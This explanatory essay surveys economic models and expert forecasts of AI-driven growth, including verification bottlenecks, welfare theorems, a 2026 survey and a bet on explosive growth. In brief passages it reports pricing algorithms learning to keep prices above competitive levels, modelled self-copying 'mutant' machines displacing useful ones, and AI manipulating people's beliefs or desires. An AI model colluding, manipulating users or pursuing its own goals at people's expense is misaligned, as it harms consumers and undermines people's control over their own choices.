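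They describe four possible futures. If some essential cognitive tasks always need people, human thought remains the bottleneck, and growth either slows because ideas get harder to find or stays near its present rate. If AI can do every task, compute becomes the bottleneck and the economy eventually grows as fast as compute does, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. Growth would speed up again only if someone invented a new kind of hardware. In their model, better ideas improve software but not hardware, because physics limits how much work a machine can get out of a unit of energy, so growth doesn't accelerate without limit.

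The figure of 20% to 30% is the weakest part of the forecast. Compute grew that fast while it was a small part of total investment, but an economy made mostly of compute would have to fund its expansion from its own output. With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, growth of 25% a year requires each unit of capital to yield 1.2 units of output, about five times what it yields now.

Growiec and colleagues also applied the framework to US data for 1968 to 2019. They attribute 42% of economic growth to human cognitive work, 28% to digital software, 24% to physical capital and 6% to physical labour. These shares depend heavily on assumptions. They assumed that technology improved by 1.5% a year, which accounts for more than half of the growth in cognitive work. When they allowed the tasks within each occupation to change over time, digital software's share rose to 47%.

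In both versions, human thought and digital software were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 0.4. The forecast of rapid growth requires the elasticity to rise above one, and data that end in 2019 can't show whether it will. Trammell and Korinek face the same problem with capital and labour, so the central uncertainty remains under the new categories but concerns different inputs.

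Growiec and colleagues compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They regard AI as a second wave of the digital revolution, as electricity was of the industrial revolution, but they expect growth to become about ten times faster. The comparison with electricity therefore doesn't settle how fast the economy will grow, which depends on whether people are still needed for some of the thinking.

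### Human verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think people will remain necessary, mainly to check what AI has done. They divide work by whether anyone can measure its results. People and AI agents can replace each other in measurable work, but an agent's work counts only if somebody can verify it:

(measurable work) = (human time) + (verified share) × (agent labour)

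(effective labour) = (human judgement)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

Human judgement is time multiplied by experience, so an hour of an expert's attention is worth more than an hour of a beginner's. Effective labour then combines with capital in a Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose α is one half, people supply 1 unit of measurable work, and the economy adds 99 units of agent labour. Effective labour rises by a factor of 10 if people can verify all the agent labour, but only 3.3 if they can verify a tenth of it. The unverified agents still use electricity and chips, and they may produce work that meets every target but isn't what people wanted. In the extreme case, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy", measured output rises sharply while people get little benefit from it.

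They expect the verified share to fall because compute keeps making AI cheaper, while checking takes human time. The first popular AI products were chatbots and image generators, whose output a person can judge in seconds. A year-long project is much harder to judge. Someone who can supervise one agent also may not have time to supervise a hundred. The number of people able to check may also shrink. Junior employees gain experience by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, and experts are recording what they know in a form that trains their replacements. The shortage of jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits this account, though it may have other causes.

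Restrepo concluded that an economy with AGI would no longer need human work to grow. Catalini and colleagues reply that people "will indeed be missed", and their equations give different results from his. If capital earns a third of income and α is one half, human judgement earns another third however many agents there are, so the labour share never approaches zero. If firms accumulate verified agents as they do other capital, agents and other capital together earn two thirds of income. By the balanced growth formula, TFP growth of 1.33% a year then produces economic growth of 4% a year, which is double today's rate but far from explosive.

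These results follow from an elasticity of substitution of one between judgement and measurable work, which Catalini and colleagues chose to keep the model simple. That choice undercuts their claim that verification strictly caps the economy, because it means output keeps rising as long as the amount of verified agent labour does. Output would stop rising only if people couldn't verify any more work in total, which depends on how good checking tools become.

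The evidence that checking is the scarce input is mixed. The number of software releases has grown far less than the amount of code, which is consistent with a shortage of checking. Mathematics offers evidence against it, because a computer can now check a proof that no person has read. Catalini and colleagues would count such checking as measurable work, so such examples can't refute them, but this means the scarce input is only the checking that programs can't do. They warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. A proof checker avoids that problem by applying fixed rules, but no such rules exist for deciding whether a care plan suits a patient.

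### AI as the firm

In a task model, a firm does little more than choose between workers and machines. A commenter on the post-AGI essay proposed modelling AI as the firm itself, arguing that once AI makes the management decisions, outsiders can't distinguish it from any other company. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes "autonomous business models", in which algorithms monitor the market, make operating decisions and adapt their tactics without constant human direction. Its two examples are a start-up and a hypothetical future for the airline Ryanair, so the description is mostly a forecast. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as an emerging economic institution, comparable to markets or contracts, because AI already influences who gets a loan, an insurance policy or a job.

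This proposal mainly affects predictions about competition. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because giving instructions inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than making contracts outside it. AI could make both cheaper, so nobody can say from theory alone whether firms would grow or shrink. Competitors may also become hard to count if copies of one AI system run many companies.

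*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence of this from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

Most growth models assume that firms compete, but market power would change who receives the income. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and it sets prices 25% above cost, workers receive only 48% of its revenue. Restrepo's wage result also depends on competition, because a single dominant employer would have no reason to bid a worker's pay up to the cost of the equivalent compute.

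### AI as the consumer

Economic models usually assume that production ultimately serves what people want. Firms pursue profit, but the profit goes to human owners, who spend it on things they want. According to the post-AGI essay, this would no longer hold if AI systems owned capital and spent the income on their own goals. Byrnes adds that these goals needn't involve buying films or cars. An AI might spend its money on curing cancer, or on factories that make something no person wants.

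Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, models both humans and machines as entities that absorb spending to maintain themselves or multiply, and supply services in return. Economists usually describe humans as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that absorb investment and supply capital services. In Korinek's model, an economy consisting only of machines is feasible. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, published by the Darden School of Business, he warns that, without corrective action, the spread of such agents would make life unlivable for most people.

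Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by economists Ely and Szentes that shows how this could happen through ordinary markets. In it, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the useful ones. For example, if useful machines grow by 20% a year and mutants by 40%, mutants that start as 1% of the total will be about half after 30 years and 99% after 60. In the model, prices stop directing resources to the useful machines, and in every stable outcome the economy consists of AI producing AI while human consumption falls to zero.

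That result depends on buyers being unable to spot the mutants, so better inspection could prevent it. Its main use is to prove that output can grow without anyone benefiting, even when no AI system breaks a law or attacks anybody.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents that needed energy to keep running. The agents produced and exchanged resources and negotiated over access, though nobody had instructed them to trade. The experiments show that current systems can behave like participants in an economy, but they are weaker evidence that AI develops such behaviour by itself, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about trade.

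Treating AI as a consumer also changes measured GDP. Suppose an economy makes $400 worth of goods for people, and its AI systems use $100 worth of electricity to make them. The electricity is an input, so GDP is $400. If the AI systems instead received $100 in wages and bought the same electricity as consumers, GDP would be $500 although nothing physical had changed. Byrnes makes the same point about slavery. Food for slaves would presumably have counted as a cost of farming, then as consumption once the workers were free.

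### Preferences that AI can change, and property that someone must protect

Economists usually take what people want as given and judge an economy by how well it satisfies those wants. The post-AGI essay compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents. Parents can often change what a child wants without force or lies, by explaining consequences or offering something new. Laws partly protect children from adults who would abuse this power, and the essay suggests that adults might need similar protection from AI. Laws that protected adults in this way would abandon the assumption that people's choices show what is good for them.

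Hadfield and Koh note that an AI assistant that shops for someone can't know exactly what that person wants, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are random and independent. But if millions of people use assistants that all favour the same marketplace, the mistakes add up, and prices no longer reflect what people want.

In one model Hadfield and Koh describe, the assistants' mistakes lower prices enough that consumers gain overall. But in another, where AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf, a person who meets just two candidates finds a better match than a clone that can search an unlimited number, when enough traits matter.

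Most models also assume that property rights hold. As the essay's author puts it, a property right is in practice often a row in a database that a government or company maintains. It is secure only while somebody can notice violations and is able and willing to stop them. If AI systems ran the registers, the courts and the police, owners would depend on those systems to respect their claims.

Byrnes thinks economics courses discourage students from considering this. They teach that trade is better than isolation, but a sufficiently powerful party can do better still by taking what it wants. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from trading with a landowner whose land is worth $1 billion. Today, courts and police make seizing the land a bad idea. If the company had a 50% chance of getting away with it and little to lose, the attempt would have an expected value of $500 million.

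### Which conclusions change

The essay estimates how fragile a forecast becomes when it rests on many unstated assumptions. If there are ten, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent and any single failure as enough to overturn the result. A commenter questioned whether a single failure would do so, asking which models reach conclusions that fail once AI systems can consume or influence what people want. To the commenter, forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share seemed unaffected.

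In reply, the author gave the central assumptions behind Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effects roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, and those behind Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality roughly one in a hundred. This doesn't fully answer the question. Acemoglu's estimate is vulnerable because of his assumptions about AI's abilities and costs, and it would be no better or worse if AI were a consumer.

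The commenter is largely right about growth. In the A·K model, growth depends on how much the economy saves, whoever does the saving. If a unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year and depreciation is 5%, a saving rate of 25% gives growth of 7.5%. If AI owners reinvested 90% of their income, growth would rise to 40%. Changes in what people want would affect the mix of goods more than how fast the economy can grow.

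Insecure property is the exception. By Albrecht's reasoning, AI equipment that loses 30% of its value a year is worth buying only if it yields at least a third of its price each year. If investors also expected to lose a fifth of their equipment to seizure each year, it would have to yield more than half its price. Growth could then fall well short of the forecasts, at least until someone had enough power to protect their own property.

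Labour's share of income also still falls under most of these proposals. It falls whether inputs are divided into hardware and software or into capital and labour, and workers would receive no more if AI systems kept their own earnings. Only the verification model reverses this result, because it assumes that human judgement always earns a fixed part of income.

The principle of comparative advantage remains true, but it no longer guarantees people jobs when AI can be copied. Economists often use it to argue that people will always have something to sell, because even a party that is better at everything gains by specialising in what it does best and buying the rest. But when an AI is busy with one task, another copy can do the next, so nobody would pay a person more than the copy costs. If the copy costs 10 cents an hour and explaining the task to a person costs 20 cents, nobody will hire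 the person at any wage.

Forecasts about ownership depend even more on the unstated assumptions. Trammell and Patel expect today's unequal shareholdings to produce extreme inequality. This outcome requires the owners' claims to survive decades of rapid change. If those claims failed, a rich shareholder could end up with as little as everyone else. Trammell and Patel's proposed global tax on capital needs governments strong enough to collect it, so it would fail in the same circumstances.

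The claim that markets serve people well is the most exposed. Economists base it partly on the first welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines those conditions and gives three examples in which supply equals demand in every market but the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency:

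- An AI assistant buys things for a person but has learned a slightly wrong version of what that person wants.
- A company sells a cheap service and uses AI to change its customers' beliefs or desires, which no price reflects.
- AI produces such convincing certificates that buyers can't distinguish genuine goods from fakes, so both sell at the same price.

Perrier also shows that an assistant's small errors in valuing purchases can do only limited harm. If its valuation of any purchase within the budget differs from its user's by at most $5, the user ends up at most $10 worse off than with the best choice. Up to $5 of the loss comes from overrating the purchase it makes, and up to $5 from underrating the best one. This result is reassuring about shopping, but not about an AI whose goals are very different from its user's.

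Economists already have names for all three failures and standard remedies for them, such as taxes, audits and liability. Perrier accepts this and argues that AI would make the failures much more common. The theorem still holds if somebody prices or regulates all of these effects. For manipulation, that would mean measuring how much harm a changed belief does.

Efficiency also depends on whose welfare counts. Perrier classifies AI systems as tools, as delegates acting for people, or as beings whose own welfare matters, but does not claim that any current system belongs in the last group. An outcome that is efficient when only people count may be inefficient when some AI systems count too, and vice versa. Even a very efficient economy could leave people with almost nothing, because efficiency in the theorem's sense does not require fairness.

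The usual answer to that problem is the second welfare theorem, under which governments can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), argues that this may fail when AI systems can copy themselves or change what others want. For example, a government that gave every AI system $1,000 would owe $1 million in total to a system and its 999 copies.

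Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes a new standard for judging an economy. She defines value as a lasting contribution to the ability of people and communities to flourish, within social and environmental limits. AI could make the usual economic measures less reliable guides to value. Production may no longer provide wages, a free service may be worth more than an expensive one, people may want things AI has taught them to want, and output may rise while health or trust declines. Ruan would keep GDP and profit as partial signals of value.

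Her theory has no equations and does not change growth forecasts, but it can reverse a judgement about whether the growth is good. Under the theory, once something essential, such as people's control over their own lives, falls below a minimum, no gain elsewhere makes up for it. Somebody would have to choose these minimums, and governments that chose different ones could reach opposite conclusions about the same economy.

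Growiec's framework predicts growth about ten times faster than today's. But in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short introduction to it, Growiec (2025) writes that he has come to believe this growth will most likely not benefit humanity.

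## Why forecasts of AI-driven growth disagree

Growiec expects growth to become about ten times faster, which is an unusual view among economists. Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and sorted the forecasters into two groups, "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists in his chart put the effect below 3% a year, while the insiders put it much higher, in some cases at 30%.

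*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes several insiders. Dario Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year. At the other extreme, the Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035.

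### The 2026 survey

Published forecasts come only from people who chose to publish one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at policy organisations. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

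Participants first forecast US growth taking everything into account, then forecast it again for each of three scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or even days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

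The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, everything considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

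The economists' median growth forecast for rapid progress by 2050 is 3.5%. The figure of about 4% in some summaries comes from the paper's abstract and describes experts in general. Even the 2.5% forecast is somewhat higher than the usual government and bank forecasts of about 2.0% for the next few years and 1.7% for the long run.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself hold back growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

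The range of possible outcomes around these medians is wide. The economists' combined forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress include a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4%. They also include a roughly one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work, compared with 62% in early 2026. A median may not reflect a substantial chance of enormous growth. Someone who sees a 25% chance of 30% growth, and otherwise expects 2.5%, has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average forecast of 9.4%.

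### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts among its sources, to test Cunningham's argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. They also found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

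A simple example shows how the two sources of disagreement compare. Suppose two economists expect 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other gives it 50%. Their average forecasts are 2.4% and 2.9%, a difference of only about half a percentage point. A third economist also expects 2.3% growth without rapid progress and gives rapid progress only a 14% chance, but expects it to bring 15% growth. That economist's average forecast is 4.1%.

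The example also shows a limit of the method. If most people expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, disagreement about how likely it is can't explain much of the spread in forecasts. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2045 to 2049. Two people could expect the same scenario in 2030 but very different AI in 2045, and the decomposition would count this as disagreement about the economy. So Cunningham may be more right than the result suggests.

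Cunningham's more basic objection to the survey is that the rapid scenario is close to AGI as he defines it, with another 20 years of progress still to come, yet participants expected it to add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth compared with the slow scenario. Some people told him that AGI could either raise or lower GDP, so the middle forecast should be moderate. He replies that the range should then extend further down as well as up, but the pessimistic forecasts are also higher under rapid progress. The economists' combined forecasts for 2030 support him. Their 10th percentile, the growth rate they thought the economy had a 90% chance of exceeding, is 1.2% under rapid progress and 0.7% overall.

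The rapid scenario falls short of AGI because AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all of them. It also describes what AI can do rather than how much people use it. But these differences don't easily justify such low forecasts. By the economists' figures, GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast. In the task model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, AI could produce that gain by doing an extra seventh of all work for free, provided the displaced workers moved to other tasks. The economists must therefore expect most of AI's abilities to go unused for two decades, or serious harm to offset the gains.

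The survey ended before the advances of autumn 2026, but a later study found similar caution about the near future. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that, in each group the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, about 80% expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like it did in 2026.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is very uncertain and not a forecast. At 4.7%, the economy would double in 15 years. Growth would probably take time to speed up, and if it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for the economy to double in the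 same 15 years.

Moll and Imas also accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out a growth explosion, and they produce one by slightly extending the undergraduate model. As in the A·K model, automation weakens the diminishing returns to capital. If capital grows by 20% a year and the workforce is constant, output grows by 6.7% a year when capital's share is one third and by 18% when it is 0.9.

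They argue that five assumptions must all hold for double-digit growth to happen in practice:

1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

A rough estimate from the task model, with an elasticity of 0.3, is that raising growth from 2% to 10% would require AI to make about 5% of the remaining human work free every year. That is three times the rate at which machines have taken over tasks in private business since 1950, and slightly above the rate in the computer industry. The best reply to Moll and Imas is that automation needn't reach the whole economy at first. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, making all cognitive work free would be enough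 for seven years of 10% growth if office workers moved to other jobs, but only two years if they didn't.

The second assumption fails if people spend most of their income on things that AI can't fully produce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. If the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and everything else grows by 2%, automated goods must make up at least 31% of spending for GDP to grow by 10%. If they start at half of spending and the elasticity of substitution between them and other goods is 0.5, their share falls below 31% in a little over three years, because they keep getting cheaper.

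Automating more products would slow or reverse this decline, so the second assumption depends partly on the first. Cunningham also points out that people have been switching to machine-made goods for 200 years. They used to rely on local tailors, musicians, actors and furniture makers, but now they order furniture from catalogues, listen to recordings and watch television. AI would give them machine-made alternatives to many more human services. This history makes a sudden return to handmade goods less likely, though it doesn't show that people will give up human teachers or nurses.

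Imas's earlier work on weak demand is one reason to doubt the third assumption. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) gives another in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, so the consumer market could shrink and leave AI companies with too little return on their innovations. But a company's sales depend on how much consumers spend in total rather than on consumption's share of GDP. If output doubled while consumption fell from 70% to 40% of output, consumers would still buy 14% more than before. This objection is weaker for the early years, when companies have to invest before the market has grown.

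Cyber incidents seem the least likely of the five obstacles to keep growth low for long. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would reduce growth from 15% to about 9% in that year. To keep growth that low, the share of output lost would have to rise by a similar amount every year, because losing a constant 5% lowers GDP but not its growth rate. Attacks could do more lasting damage if governments or firms responded by restricting AI, which would slow automation.

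On the last assumption, Cunningham replies that faster growth in research effort eventually raises the growth rate of technology in proportion. With the ratio of 0.35 that Korinek and colleagues use, technology grows 1.7% a year when research effort grows 5% a year. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year and human researchers were no longer a constraint, technology growth would eventually reach 27% a year, though that could take a long time.

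World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That result assumes the work AI can't do never becomes a bottleneck. If it did, the extra growth would gradually fade.

Double-digit growth doesn't depend on the fifth assumption, however. In the A·K model, cheap artificial workers can produce growth above 10% without technical progress. Explosive technology is necessary only if the growth rate is to keep rising or if artificial workers are too expensive to produce fast growth by themselves. The fourth assumption is also stronger than necessary, because a fast-growing economy could withstand some cyber damage. Moll and Imas are right that the growth models leave out important obstacles, but wrong that every assumption on their list must hold.

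The assumptions are related, like the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu considered. For instance, AI that could quickly automate most work would probably automate much of research too. Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore make double-digit growth look too unlikely.

Moll and Imas argue against the AI insiders, but their baseline of 4% to 5% growth is higher than the economists' median in the survey's rapid scenario. Most of those economists would probably consider them optimists.

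### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that five people, not including Imas, agreed to on X in August 2026. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill have staked $60,000 on explosive growth. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against it, of which Ho put up $200,000.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay his $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or related risks.

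At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance. But an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. If everyone were twice as rich when MacAskill's side won, and an extra dollar were worth half as much, the break-even chance would be one third. A person who thought explosive growth had a 25% chance could then reasonably bet against it. The odds are therefore only a rough guide to what the five people believe.

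The bet also tests a narrower claim than the one in Moll and Imas's essay. If output per person grew by 12% a year for seven years, it would more than double, and Moll would win the bet even though growth had reached double digits. A win for MacAskill's side would refute the essay, but a loss would not settle whether growth could pass 10% after 2033.

### Why debate changed so few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. At first, the median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. Nobody could check such a forecast for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting the other group's answers, which required them to understand its arguments. After debate, the superforecasters'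 median fell to 2.5% while the experts' remained at 25%, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so simple misunderstanding can't be the main explanation.

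The Asterisk essay by the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth argues that forecasts disagree because the arguments behind them are weak. A growth model can produce explosive growth or growth at the usual pace, depending on its assumptions, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People therefore keep their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

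Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how much evidence would be needed. The table starts from the two groups' final forecasts.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if growth will explode | Superforecaster, starting at 2.5% | AI expert, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 11% | 63% |
| 13 | 25% | 81% |
| 100 | 72% | 97% |

A superforecaster would need to see evidence 13 times more likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't to reach the experts' initial probability. The same evidence would raise an expert's probability to 81%. Their forecasts would nearly agree only if the evidence were overwhelming.

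The table assumes that both sides agree on how strong the evidence is, but they often don't. Someone who expects AI to automate research may see the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 as strong evidence of coming growth. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think adoption determines how fast AI affects the economy, have reason to see them as almost no evidence. Further progress in AI could therefore make forecasters disagree more, at least until its economic effects become clear.

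Forecasters who agree on the history of growth can still start from different beliefs. In the 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu argued that growth has sped up before, with farming and again with industry, so another large acceleration would fit the historical pattern. If world growth rose from 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 3% now, it increased thirtyfold, and another thirtyfold increase would bring it to 90%. But the same change is a rise of 2.9 percentage points, and another rise of that size would bring growth to only 5.9%. There have been too few accelerations to show which comparison is better.

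### Incentives and selection

Moll and Imas suggest several reasons why people might expect too much growth. People who work on AI may extrapolate from their own surroundings, where the technology has changed a great deal, to industries where it has changed very little. Some may believe what they would like to be true, and others may be too attracted to the mathematics of growth theory. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in high forecasts, because investors will pay more for a company that might transform the economy.

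Economists have different incentives. A forecaster who predicts 2.5% growth in an economy that usually grows by 2% will rarely be badly wrong, whereas one who predicts 30% risks looking foolish within a few years. Economists are also trained on models that fit a long period of steady growth, so those models may seem more general than they are. Agreement within a group is weaker evidence when its members share training and incentives, though this doesn't show that either group is mistaken.

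Charles Jones's career shows how hard it is to sort people by their interests. His 2026 article on AI's economic future emphasises the weak links that could delay faster growth. According to its author note, Anthropic approached him about a job after he finished the article, and he began paid work there on 30 June. He then co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which range from modest to extreme.

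Insiders look so extreme in Cunningham's collection partly because people with dramatic views have more reason to publish them, and journalists have more reason to quote them. The AI experts in the 2026 survey had a median forecast of 3% growth for the late 2040s, far below the figures from Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Many of those experts also came from policy organisations, and they may be more cautious than the staff of AI companies.

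The survey has a selection problem, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference. But they couldn't correct for differences in opinion between the people who completed the survey and those who didn't. For example, people who find talk of explosive growth absurd may have been less willing to spend eight hours answering questions about it. The researchers paid participants for their time and gave prizes for good explanations, but they didn't reward accuracy.

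The researchers' own views are unlikely to explain the modest forecasts, since the team included Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have both worked on models of explosive growth.
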